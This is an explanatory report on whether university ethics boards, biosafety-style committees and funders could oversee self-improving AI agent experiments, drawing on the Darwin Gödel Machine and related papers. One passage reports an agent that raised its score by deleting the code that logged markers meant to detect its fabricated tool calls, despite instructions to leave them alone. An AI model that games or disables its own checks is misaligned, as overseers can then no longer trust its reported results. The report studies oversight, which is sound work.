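# University ethics review and funding conditions for self-improving agent experiments

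## Self-improving agent experiments at universities and who could oversee them

A self-improving agent is an AI system that changes its own code, instructions, training data or weights to perform better, and then works from the changed version. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and in 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Nobody has built a practical one, because such proofs are infeasible for realistic systems. University groups have built looser versions, in which a language model writes the change and a test replaces the proof.

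A university group that wants to run a self-improving agent usually needs no approval from anyone outside the group. Universities do have prior review, in which someone other than the researcher must approve a study before it starts, but they apply it to research on people and to regulated biology. Funders occasionally add their own terms. A program that edits its own source code usually falls under none of these requirements, and whether it should is disputed.

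### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues), released in May 2025, describes a coding agent that rewrites itself over many generations. Four of the five authors list the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute. Three list Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, and two of those three also list the university.

The experiment starts from one simple agent: a language model inside a scaffold, the ordinary program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a work loop. This scaffold had two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. Only the scaffold changes, and since the scaffold is a folder of Python code, improving it is a coding task like any other. The loop goes like this:

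1. The program keeps an archive of every working agent produced so far. At the start the archive holds one.
2. It draws a parent from the archive at random, but not evenly. Each agent's weight is s × h, where s = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) for a benchmark score α, and h = 1/(1 + n) for an agent with n children that can still edit code. So a childless agent that scores 50% is about ten times as likely a pick as a childless one that scores 20%, and its first working child halves its weight. Agents with perfect scores drop out; no other agent's chance ever falls to zero.
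3. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and writes up one general improvement as if it were an ordinary software issue. The parent then implements that improvement in its own code. The result is a child.
4. The child sits a coding benchmark: ten tasks first, then fifty more if it passes that stage. On the more expensive of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents get another 140.
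5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even when it scores worse than its parent. Otherwise the program throws it away. Only 51.3% of children survived this step on that benchmark.

The agent cannot alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The authors left that for later work.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains came from mundane changes that let the agents view a range of lines instead of a whole file, replace a string instead of overwriting the file, and make several attempts and have another model choose among them.

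To measure how much self-improvement contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran a control in which the original agent did all the editing, so that better agents never became better editors. It still reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, so the recursive part added about eleven points, less than ordinary search had already added. A version without the archive, which always built on the latest agent, reached only 23.0%. They report repeat runs only for Polyglot, not for SWE-bench. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, mostly in fees to model companies, which fits within a normal research grant.

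In one side experiment, researchers set their system to fix a fault in its underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and result, such as a list of passing tests, without running anything. The researchers' code inserted special markers whenever a tool ran, then checked whether the model had copied those markers into its plain text. Each agent got a score of up to 2. One agent reached 1.67 without tampering. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting the code that logged the markers, although it had been told to leave the markers alone. The imaginary tool calls continued as before, but the detector could no longer find them.

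Zhang and colleagues call this "objective hacking". They had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and found that objective hacking happened more often when the agents could see them. Nothing left the sandbox, the agents' isolated computing environment, and the test covered three tasks. The episode is therefore weak evidence of danger to anyone, but better evidence that a rising score is no substitute for having someone read the edits.

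The paper states that the work involved no human subjects or personal data and so did not require ethics-board approval. The researchers used commercial models under the sellers' terms of service. Funding came from the Vector Institute, two Canadian public funding schemes, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Futures and a private donor. The ethics statement does not suggest that any of these parties reviewed the experiment in advance.

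*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) extended the archive method by letting an agent learn from its record across several tasks, or from another agent's attempt at the same task. The experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model (one whose parameters anybody can download and run). The agent improved from 68.3% to 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and from 50.8% to 93.2% on 60 Polyglot tasks. The models and task samples differ from those of 2025, so the comparison is loose, but the new starting agent already scored higher than the final agent from 2025. The SWE-bench run took 96 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors, and the Polyglot run took 40.

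### A forerunner with fewer fixed parts

*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system, went further than either in one respect, because it let the agent rewrite the part of itself that does the rewriting. Its authors were all at Peking University, UC Santa Barbara or the University of Arizona.

They set out the difference in two lines of notation. Let π be the agent's policy, its way of solving problems, and let r be the score that the policy earns. In earlier automated methods a learning procedure I updates the policy,

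π(t+1) = I(π(t), r(t)),

and I stays as its human designers wrote it. In the Gödel Agent both change at once, in pursuit of a stated goal g:

π(t+1), I(t+1) = I(t)(π(t), I(t), r(t), g).

The agent reads its own code from the computer's memory and overwrites parts of it while it runs, a technique called monkey patching. It can inspect itself, test its current policy, update its code, or call the whole procedure again.

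The results were uneven. Running on GPT-3.5, the agent scored 64.2% on a set of multilingual school mathematics problems, against 53.4% for the best earlier automated method and 28.0% for a model that simply reasons step by step. On graduate-level science questions it scored 34.9% against the earlier method's 34.6%, a difference well within the error margins of about three points. More freedom to self-modify did not reliably improve performance, at least with the models of 2024. It does make oversight harder, because the agent may replace the update procedure that a reviewer approved at the start.

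### Scaffolds, weights and whole research projects

These systems all change scaffolds. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from changing the underlying model. The distinction matters for oversight because a modified scaffold is text, so someone can read it, compare it with the previous version and undo the change.

Other experiments change the model's weights. In STaR, an early method of this type, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, a program keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, and the researchers train the model on those and repeat the process. This produces new weights that nobody can check line by line. A single project can also move from changing the scaffold to changing the weights. Zhang and colleagues list as future work an agent that rewrites its own training script and so updates its own model.

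Another type of experiment automates the whole research process, so that the agent proposes ideas, runs the experiments and judges what to keep. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a recursive form of this, in which the agent works on making the research itself more efficient as well as on the product. According to the paper, it is still unclear whether such loops speed up research at the frontier.

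The literature on all this is big and untidy. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what each system improves:

| What the system improves | Papers | Share posted in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its behaviour in use (answers, scaffold, stored skills, weights adjusted on the fly) | 393 | 74% |
| Its weights, through a training phase | 340 | 69% |
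| The evaluator that decides what counts as better | 318 | 82% |
| The research process | 139 | 76% |
| None of these: theory, limits and safety | 60 | 57% |

In their main search, output grew from single digits per quarter in early 2024 to roughly 500 papers in the second quarter of 2026. These counts are uncertain because the collection is a sample, the search method favoured recent work, and one person checked the classification. About one in seven of the 379 papers in a second round of searching were off topic. The first row also includes many papers in which a model only redrafts an answer and carries nothing over to the next task, which is not a self-improving agent in the sense used here. The 1,250 papers therefore do not all describe systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine. Still, the projects are plainly too numerous and varied for a single rule about "self-improvement" to mean the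 same thing in each.

Chen and colleagues also asked who validates the improvement. In nearly all the papers, an automatic signal is used to judge it and people audit the outcome. Fully automatic cases are rare, and Chen and colleagues consider A-Evolve-Training the closest of them to an AI system developing another AI system. It ran the post-training (later tuning) of a 30-billion-parameter model for four rounds over several weeks with no human in the loop, and placed 8th of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard. Humans had still set its objective and the range of things it could try. Chen and colleagues call the literature on governance "thin but pointed". Their examples concern thresholds on training compute and tests for biological risk, not who should approve an experiment.

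### Bodies that could do the overseeing

For oversight, most academics would think first of the ethics committee. In the United States this is the institutional review board (IRB), which can approve a study, require changes or refuse it under a federal regulation called the Common Rule. The rule covers research on human subjects, roughly living people whom researchers study directly or through identifiable private information, so an IRB does not normally review a program that edits itself. Research ethics committees in the UK, the EU and elsewhere do equivalent work, sometimes with a wider remit.

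Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) review laboratory work with recombinant DNA under guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health. They have no authority over software, but they come up in this debate as a precedent because they consider what an experiment could release and how well the laboratory contains it, whether or not it involves human participants.

Funders can attach conditions to the grants they give. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a main federal funder of academic computer science, already asks reviewers to weigh a project's "broader impacts", meaning its possible benefits to society. The European Commission screens the projects it funds for ethical problems. Universities can also set conditions when they fund research themselves. Stanford requires AI researchers to complete an Ethics and Society Review before it releases certain internal grants.

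Computing suppliers could also oversee these experiments, because they can refuse or close an account. Zhang and colleagues depended on companies that sell access to models. Liu and colleagues downloaded their models, so they did not depend on a model company, but they thank a national computing centre at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and quote two of its project numbers, so a public body allocated resources to the work. The nearest US counterpart is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme that gives researchers computing, data and models. A group with an open-weight model and its own processors needs neither a model company nor a computing centre.

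Most universities also have an information-security office, which sets rules for machines on the campus network and can disconnect them, and a safety office, which inspects laboratories for chemical, radiation and similar hazards. Neither ordinarily reviews research code before it runs. But both are used to enforcing standing rules, and a rule about where an agent may run is fairly similar to one about where solvents may be kept.

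### Four positions

One position is that universities need a new committee, probably modeled on biosafety committees, to review the plan for a self-improving agent before the first run. Such a committee could have examined the Darwin Gödel Machine's self-improvement loop, sandbox and benchmarks, but not the agents that mattered, because the run had not yet produced them.

Others would skip the committee and put conditions on money and compute, using contracts that researchers already sign. Funders and providers could then enforce the conditions by withholding either one. However, oversight would depend on where a project gets its resources. The Darwin Gödel Machine had several funders and used models from two companies, any of which could have set terms, while a group with spare hardware might have no one overseeing it.

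Laboratory safety rules would govern how a group runs an agent, but not whether it may run one. They would cover safeguards such as isolation, network access and records of each change. Both Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues already chose similar safeguards for themselves, so the proposal would make good practice compulsory and have somebody check that groups follow it.

The last position is that no prior review is needed. Groups would carry on as they do now, answerable afterwards through publication, peer review and the general law. The numbers that Chen and colleagues report strengthen the case for this, because a committee reviewing that many projects would spend most of its time on ones that tweak a prompt or redraft an answer. A defender can also point to the deleted markers. That problem was discovered during the run, from the agent's own edits, and it is hard to see what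 question on an application form would have revealed it beforehand.

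## Why human-subjects review does not cover these experiments

An IRB can stop a study before it starts, so it is the natural first candidate to review self-improving agent experiments. Its authority to review them depends on how the Common Rule defines research and human subjects.

### Applying the Common Rule to an agent that edits its own code

The US Common Rule applies to human-subjects research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). The Darwin Gödel Machine work probably falls outside the rule on funding alone, because Canadian bodies and private donors paid for it. Canada's public research funders have their own ethics policy, but it also deals with research involving humans.

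A US group with a federal grant would next have to check its work against the definitions in 45 CFR 46.102. The definition of research is easy to satisfy. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", and expressly includes testing and evaluation. A paper that shows other groups how to build a self-improving agent fits this definition. Some people have argued that collecting data only to train or check an algorithm is not research. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advised HHS, addressed this argument in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). It accepted the argument only where nobody intends to use the algorithm beyond its original dataset.

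The experiment fails the next test, which is whether it involves a human subject. A human subject is "a living individual about whom an investigator" gathers information in either of two ways. The first is through intervention or interaction with the person. Intervention includes "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment", and interaction includes "communication or interpersonal contact between investigator and subject". The second, which needs no contact, is by obtaining, using, studying, analysing or generating identifiable private information.

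Neither the agent nor the model inside it is a living individual. The agent runs commands in a sandbox, and the researchers read its logs. The researchers communicate with no one outside the team, and the only environment the agent manipulates is a folder of Python code.

The benchmark is a slightly harder case, because real people wrote the bug reports in SWE-bench and a username can appear in one. A researcher can argue that the reports are not private. Private information covers behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect that nobody is watching or recording, and details given for a specific purpose that a person "can reasonably expect will not be made public". Someone who posts on a public bug tracker can expect neither. The rule also exempts later research on identifiable information that is already publicly available, so the project would be exempt even if an IRB disagreed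 about the usernames. It would be weaker to argue that the reports are about software and not about the people who wrote them. SACHRP rejected similar reasoning when it considered a researcher who scrapes photographs of faces from websites, concluding that the regulation never intended anyone to ask whether the pictures were really "about" the people in them.

The IRB therefore cannot approve, change or refuse the experiment under the rule. SACHRP thought the regulations left IRBs little "wiggle room" in deciding whether the rule applies.

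### The long-range-effects clause

If the project did have a human subject, the IRB would gain jurisdiction, but over a fairly narrow set of risks. Before approving a study, Section 46.111 requires the IRB to find that risks to subjects are as low as sound research design allows, and reasonable in relation to any benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. The Justice Department's version of these criteria, the eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, still opened with risks to subjects as of July 2026.

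The second item on the list, 46.111(a)(2), also has an exclusion. The IRB should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it weighs. The regulation's example is effects on public policy. The exclusion uses "should not" where the surrounding requirements use "shall", but SACHRP called it a prohibition and expected most IRBs to read it broadly enough to exclude harms to whole groups, such as profiling.

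For self-improving agents, the clause excludes one of the main reasons anyone would want a review. If a group publishes a better method of self-improvement and someone elsewhere uses it to build an agent that breaks into computers, the harm comes from applying the knowledge. An IRB should not consider that harm, even if every member thinks it likely.

There is a reasonable case for excluding harms to society at large from IRB review. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (SACHRP, 2022) describes such effects as speculative and often highly contingent. Without some limit, an IRB could also block a study because its members disliked the policies that might follow from the findings. However, an IRB may still count the importance of the knowledge in a study's favour, and SACHRP objected in its paper on AI that benefits to society at large could therefore count while harms could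 not. When reviewing a self-improving agent, an IRB could consider the prospect of better software tools but not of better malware.

If an agent escaped its sandbox during the run and damaged somebody's server, the long-range clause would not exclude that harm, because the experiment itself would have caused it. But the approval criteria refer to risks to "subjects", and the server's owner is not a subject.

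SACHRP wanted IRBs to consider such bystanders anyway. It pointed out that the regulations do not forbid this, that many IRBs already do it, and that researchers must report unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects "or others". A typical case is a relative who catches an infection from someone in a medical study. SACHRP said IRBs should consider a risk to bystanders only if it exceeds the ordinary risks of daily life, is reasonably foreseeable, and involves harm that is "causally proximal", meaning that the harm follows directly from the research and not from a further chain of events.

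Damage to a server would probably count as causally proximal, but its foreseeability is harder to establish. SACHRP treated a risk as unforeseeable if it had never occurred before and nobody could predict it from earlier studies or similar work, and self-modifying software can readily produce such behaviour. Published incidents help. Zhang and colleagues reported an agent that deleted the markers meant to catch its fault, so a reviewer can reasonably ask the next group what would happen if their agent did the same. But SACHRP's advice concerns bystanders to a human-subjects study, and a project with no subjects does not go to the IRB even if it has bystanders.

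### The ethics item on the NeurIPS checklist

Publishing a paper adds little further review. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has authors include a completed checklist in their paper. Item 15 covers risks to study participants, whether the researchers disclosed those risks, and whether they obtained approval from an IRB or its equivalent.

In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) present a cybersecurity agent that revises its own scaffold. They answered "N/A" to item 15, explaining that "IRB-style review is not applicable" because the work involved no human subjects or contact with participants.

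"N/A" is the correct answer under the form's guidelines, which define it as meaning that the paper involves neither crowdsourcing nor research with human subjects. The answer is therefore the same whether the program in the paper does something harmless or teaches itself to break into computers.

Other checklist items cover wider harms. Authors must say whether they discuss negative effects on society and whether they describe safeguards for releasing anything with a high risk of misuse. They answer these questions themselves, and neither requires them to say whether anyone else approved the experiment. They also complete the checklist for a finished paper, after the agent has already run, so it may make them think about what they release but cannot serve as prior review.

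### When people enter the experiment

The boundary is less clear once an agent deals with people, and self-improving agents can do so in several ways.

In the mildest case, a group might pay people to judge which of two versions of an agent writes the better answer, then let the agent revise itself based on their verdicts. The researchers communicate with the raters and analyse their responses, but whether the raters are human subjects depends on whether those responses are information about them. A record of which arguments a person finds convincing is much more likely to count than a verdict that a piece of code works, which is mainly information about the code.

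Even when a study involves human raters, it may be exempt. One exemption covers brief, harmless tasks for adults who agree in advance, if the study meets a further condition, such as keeping records that do not readily identify them. Examples in the regulation include playing an online game and solving puzzles. For crowdsourcing, NeurIPS separately asks for the instructions given to participants and details of their pay. These provisions protect the raters but do not address the self-improvement loop.

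If the study is not exempt, the loop could matter to an IRB in one respect, because it changes the agent after the study is approved. HHS regulations require investigators to report proposed changes to an approved study and wait for the IRB's approval before making them, unless a change is needed to remove an immediate hazard to a subject. An agent that rewrites its instructions overnight may give the next day's raters a different experience, but the regulations do not specifically address whether each rewrite needs approval. An IRB could approve a range of changes at the outset, but only if the application made clear that the agent would be changing.

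If an agent emails strangers and the researchers want to learn how they respond, the recipients are very likely human subjects. It would be odd if researchers could avoid the rule by having software send the emails, even though the definition of interaction refers to contact between "investigator and subject" and an agent is not an investigator. The exemption for harmless tasks would not help the researchers, since it requires people to agree beforehand.

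An agent with access to an email account might also write to a stranger without anyone planning it, in the course of some other task. The researchers were not studying that person and may not have wanted a reply. If they delete the exchange, the recipient looks more like one of SACHRP's bystanders than a subject. But the recipient may have become a subject after the fact if the researchers analyse the reply for their paper, because they are then using information from an interaction with a living individual. Prior review cannot deal well with a status that depends on what the researchers do later, though reviewers could at least ask why the agent has an email account.

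A project that uses personal data can fall under the rule even if it involves no contact with the people the data describes. An agent that reads people's private messages to improve its performance would obtain identifiable private information for its researchers. The 2018 revision added the word "generates" to the definition of a human subject, so the rule can also cover an agent that combines anonymous datasets and works out who is in them.

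The exemptions here are also broad. They cover publicly available information, and information that researchers record without readily identifying people, provided they don't contact those people or try to re-identify them. SACHRP thought these exemptions could cover much AI research, and that they predated the widespread use of large-scale data. It thought much of the resulting work complied with the rules but did not protect people adequately. For the few data studies that needed review, it expected IRBs to find minimal risk and waive consent. IRBs could use an expedited procedure, in which the chair or one experienced member can approve a study without a meeting.

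The clearest recent case of an ethics committee with a real role comes from the University of Zurich, where the Common Rule did not apply. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, revealed that researchers from the university had been posting there through AI-run accounts. Over several months, the accounts left more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that a language model wrote them. Some posed as people with particular histories, including a rape survivor. Others tailored their arguments to a user's likely age, gender and politics, which another model had inferred from the user's earlier posts.

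A university ethics committee reviewed the plan beforehand. According to the university, the committee warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers went ahead without telling the forum's users, although the forum banned undisclosed AI content. After the outcry, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and the team decided not to publish.

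The accounts did not rewrite their own code, so they were not self-improving agents. The committee had a role because the study tried to change real people's minds, and it had no comparable reason to review the software alone. The moderators also complained that the researchers first described one kind of argument to the committee, then switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again. If that complaint is accurate, the researchers themselves made the kind of change that a self-improving agent could make without any person deciding on it.

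### What IRB guidance on AI covers

University guidance on AI follows the same boundary. NC State University's guidance covers human-subjects research in which AI interacts with participants, serves as an intervention, manipulates their environment, or handles or generates information about them. An agent working alone on its own source code does none of these things. The guidance also settles the email case sensibly, at least where the researchers planned it.

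The University of Washington's human-subjects office has gone further. It now interprets "human subject" to include some research that uses AI on de-identified data, because someone might work out whose data it is. As a result, some projects that were previously exempt from IRB review now need it. Researchers covered by the guidance must also submit a supplementary form on AI, with a plan for managing its risks. But the guidance applies only to human-subjects research led by School of Medicine investigators, and the wider interpretation still addresses a risk to the people behind the data.

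Federal discussion has been similar. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the HHS office responsible for the Common Rule, held a workshop on AI in research involving humans. OHRP's *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024) raises the broader question of what AI to create, but the workshop dealt only with human research. Eto, Miller and Lifson (2026) propose matching the level of oversight to a project's maturity and its potential impact on people. This is closer to what a reviewer of self-improving agents would need, but their framework is for healthcare.

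SACHRP came closest to questioning the boundary of human-subjects review. In *Considerations for IRB Review of Research Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the committee reported that it could not agree on a concise description of AI to start from. By October 2022 it was asking whether the definition of a human subject let IRBs protect groups as well as individuals. It thought universities should address harms to the communities they serve, but preferred federal action on harms that spread further, because separate local rules would protect some people better than others. SACHRP (2022) noted when publishing its recommendations that they were advisory and did not represent HHS policy.

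### Extending review by choice

A university may go beyond the federal minimum. The most familiar way is to apply the Common Rule to all its human-subjects research, whoever pays for it. Universities could opt into this by ticking a box on their federalwide assurance, the form in which they promise HHS to follow the rule.

Recent efforts have instead aimed to lighten IRB review. Report on Research Compliance's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP* (2026) reports that OHRP, which had been losing staff to layoffs and a hiring freeze since spring 2025, announced that June that it planned to remove the box but did not follow up. Universities can already untick it. HHS has dissolved SACHRP, and a successor committee made up mostly of former members chose as its first project a lighter form of review for minimal-risk studies outside federal rules. One speaker at its December 2025 webcast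 complained of "mission creep" in IRB offices. People who want IRBs to do less paperwork are unlikely to support extending review to coding-agent experiments.

Ticking the box would not bring those agents under review, because it changes which funding sources trigger the rule but leaves the definition of a human subject unchanged. Washington's wider reading shows that a university can stretch the definition, but the data still involved a person. To cover an agent that only edits itself, a university would need its own policy with a different trigger, such as software that modifies its own code while it has network access.

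A federal agency might be able to do something similar. Under 46.101(d) of HHS's text, the head of a department or agency may require research that it conducts, supports or regulates, but that the rule does not otherwise cover, to meet "some or all" of the rule's requirements. Read literally, that could include experiments with self-improving agents. But most of an IRB's approval criteria concern consent, privacy, the fair selection of subjects and the risks to them, and the IRB would have no subjects to apply them to.

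## The case for a university committee modelled on biosafety review

Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) consider harm to anybody, including laboratory staff and people living nearby, so they are a more promising model than IRBs for reviewing self-improving agents.

Many people have called for review boards for AI research, but *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) is one of the few proposals to work out who would sit on one and which projects it would have to review. Jordan compared the US committees that review research on people, animals and recombinant DNA. She concluded that the last of these, the biosafety committee, was probably the best model because it deals with the research whose effects are most uncertain.

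### Jordan's committee

Under Jordan's design, each university would have a committee of at least seven people with expertise in designing and programming AI, including at least one community member with no tie to the university. As AI systems became more capable, one member would speak "for" them, as vets do for laboratory animals. A named university official would be responsible for the committee's work, and the university would assure a government body in writing that it follows the rules.

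The committee would consider only the risk of harm to people, animals, the environment and national security. It would not judge a project's methods, its feasibility or the overall value of AI research. Applicants would describe the system, anyone who would interact with it, its network access and security measures, their ties to industry and their plans for publishing. They would also declare any dual use, where legitimate research could help someone cause serious harm.

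Jordan sorts AI systems into four risk groups. Group 1 poses no threat to the welfare or decision-making of people or animals. Group 2 could interfere with these to a limited extent if nobody takes precautions in time, and her examples include autocorrect that makes people worse at spelling. Group 3 could interfere significantly, so researchers should develop countermeasures alongside the system. Group 4 could do irreparable harm for which countermeasures are a distant prospect, such as a superintelligent system that copies itself beyond human control. The group and the type of experiment together determine the review:

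| Review before the work starts | Risk groups | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University and federal committees | 3 and 4 | Deploying a system that nobody can reliably correct or shut down |
| University committee, with federal advice on containment | 3 | Deploying a self-replicating or self-correcting system on a network with few controls |
| University committee and the human or animal committee, with federal advice | 2 and 3 | Trying out a self-correcting algorithm on monitored volunteers |
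| University committee | 2 | First tests of a learning algorithm that has no contact with people or animals |
| Notice to the university committee | 1 | Reverse engineering an existing system in a laboratory |
| None | Not specified | A classroom demonstration on a machine with no network |

The Darwin Gödel Machine corrects itself, but it ran in a sandbox and had no contact with the public. It probably belongs in the fourth row, so the university committee would have had to approve it before the first run. Jordan's risk groups make this less certain. They cover self-modification less well than her examples of experiments do, because they mostly measure interference with human judgement. A program that rewrites Python files and has no users could arguably fall into group 1, below autocorrect.

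Riskier projects would go up to a federal committee. Jordan based this on the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which held public hearings on individual projects that raised unusual concerns. But the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had proposed ending that committee's review of human gene-transfer studies, and in April 2019 it turned the committee into a general advisory body. Jordan reports the change but still treats the new body as a check on individual projects.

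She also wanted a public register of AI projects, like those for clinical trials. She warned that review boards can become slow and expensive, that powerful interests can capture them, and that researchers may ignore a board that has too little money or authority.

### How a biosafety committee works

The biosafety system grew out of a voluntary moratorium in 1974 and 1975, when scientists paused some recombinant DNA experiments because they could not predict what the altered organisms might do. NIH then issued its guidelines, which still require universities to have institutional biosafety committees (IBCs). By September 2019, there were 1,362 registered IBCs.

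An IBC has at least five members. At least two must have no other connection to the institution and must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment, according to the guidelines reproduced in the University of Miami's committee checklist (2014).

Biosafety review starts with the organism's risk group, numbered from 1 to 4 according to how badly the organism could harm people and whether prevention or treatment exists. Biosafety levels, also numbered 1 to 4, specify how to contain it, from ordinary laboratory practice to maximum-containment facilities. A group 3 organism often goes into a level 3 laboratory, but not automatically, because the committee also considers what the researchers plan to do with it. In 1995, NIH's advisers agreed that the risk group was only initial guidance.

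The type of experiment determines who must approve it. Researchers need approval from both the institutional biosafety committee (IBC) and the NIH director to give a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need to control the disease it causes. Many other experiments need only the IBC's approval before they begin. For some low-risk work, researchers notify the committee when they start, and other work is exempt. Universities can be stricter. For example, NJIT's *Policy on Biosafety* requires the committee to register, review and approve all research with biohazards before it starts.

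NIH enforces this through its grants. As a condition of funding, a university that takes NIH money for recombinant DNA research must follow the guidelines in all such research, whoever pays for it. A professor with a private donor therefore cannot avoid the IBC if a colleague has an NIH grant for similar work. Some universities go further. Tuskegee University, for example, applies its biosafety policy to teaching as well as research, whether or not the work has a sponsor.

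Biosafety review has recently become more open. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, records that NIH began publishing committee rosters on 1 June 2025 and expects universities to post the minutes of meetings held on or after that date.

NIH now wants to replace the guidelines. The draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover all laboratory biomedical research with biohazards that may endanger human health, including natural pathogens and toxins. It would apply at any institution that receives any NIH funding, even if none of the money pays for such work. IBC approval would last at most three years. Universities would have to publish reports of incidents and could report near misses confidentially to a national centre.

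The draft would also reduce review for low-risk work. The present guidelines do not let one member, or a few, approve research on behalf of the whole IBC, but the draft would allow this for classes such as work with well-understood cell lines (NIH, 2026). Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and Harvard Medical School still listed the draft as under consideration in late November.

Delegated review matters for AI because there are so many projects. A full committee could not sensibly discuss every project of the kind Chen and colleagues counted, but one qualified member could clear most of them quickly and refer the rest to the committee.

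### What a committee could have asked about the Darwin Gödel Machine

The best argument for such a committee is that someone outside the project would examine the safeguards while they are still easy to change. One of Zhang and colleagues' agents deleted the code that logged the markers. Without having to predict this, a reviewer with experience in computer security could have asked whether the agent could edit anything the researchers relied on to monitor it. If so, the committee could have made approval conditional on moving the logging out of the agent's reach.

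The committee could also have required someone to read the agent's edits at set intervals, and required the group to return for review before switching to a stronger model or adding network access. Biosafety committees already work in a similar way. Under the NIH draft, researchers need approval before making any change that could affect the original safety assessment.

The argument for a committee is that not every research group is careful enough to do all this for itself, and that the people who built a safeguard are not the best people to find its gaps. Community members would bring a different perspective, since they have no stake in the paper and share the risk if something gets out.

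Universities would not have to wait for a new law, whereas Jordan thought her federal committee would need authority from Congress. The NIH draft would let universities give institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) duties beyond biohazards, so a university could send agent experiments to its existing committee and add members who understand software. But a university acting alone could enforce compliance only through its own employment and research rules, while NIH can make compliance with IBC review a condition of its funding.

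### Dual-use policy from 2012 to 2026

Biosafety review mainly concerns accidents. Dual-use policy adds the risk that somebody will misuse the results, a kind of harm that the Common Rule tells IRBs not to consider.

The US government's 2012 policy defined "dual use research of concern" as life sciences research reasonably expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that could be directly misapplied to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The policy combined a list of dangerous organisms and toxins with seven kinds of experiment, such as making an organism more harmful or helping it resist treatment. *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) traces most of the categories in today's policy to the Fink Report, a 2004 study of biotechnology and security.

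The 2012 policy required federal agencies to review the projects they funded. A second policy, in 2014, required universities to identify and review such work themselves. Guidance in 2017 added a process for research on potential pandemic pathogens, and a 2024 policy combined all of these. It encouraged but did not require universities to oversee computational work that could directly help someone design a dangerous agent. In April 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) was still suggesting that Congress extend dual-use oversight to the private sector and to "in silico" research, which is done entirely on computers.

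The following month President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research (roughly, work that makes a biological agent more dangerous). The order gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but the replacement arrived more than ten months after that deadline. The order also called for a strategy on dangerous research without federal funding by 1 November 2025. The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* complained that this deadline had been missed too.

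The United States Government (2026) dated its new Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research 20 July and released it on 28 July. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, at home or abroad, and for life sciences research involving countries or organisations "of concern". The gain-of-function definition has two parts. First, the work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

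- making a biological agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Second, the work must be capable of "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals.

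Work that could potentially produce one of these results may still get federal money, but only after a review to make sure that it stays out of the banned category:

1. Before applying, the lead researcher decides whether the proposal meets either definition and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it might, the researcher and a review entity at the university write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the project, they add a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks.
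3. A single independent body for the whole government reviews these documents and makes a recommendation to the agency, if possible within 90 days. Emergencies and urgent national-security work can get a faster review.
4. If the agency funds the project, the university's review entity checks it at least once a year. The researcher must stop if the risk rises, and must notify the university and the agency within 24 hours if the work may have entered the banned category.

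The university's review entity must have at least five members with relevant life sciences expertise and no conflicts of interest. The policy encourages universities to include local residents and IBC members. Each university must also appoint an official to certify applications. It must train its researchers every year and evaluate all its life sciences research, including privately funded work. If any privately funded work falls in the banned or potentially dangerous categories, the university must report it to its main federal funder.

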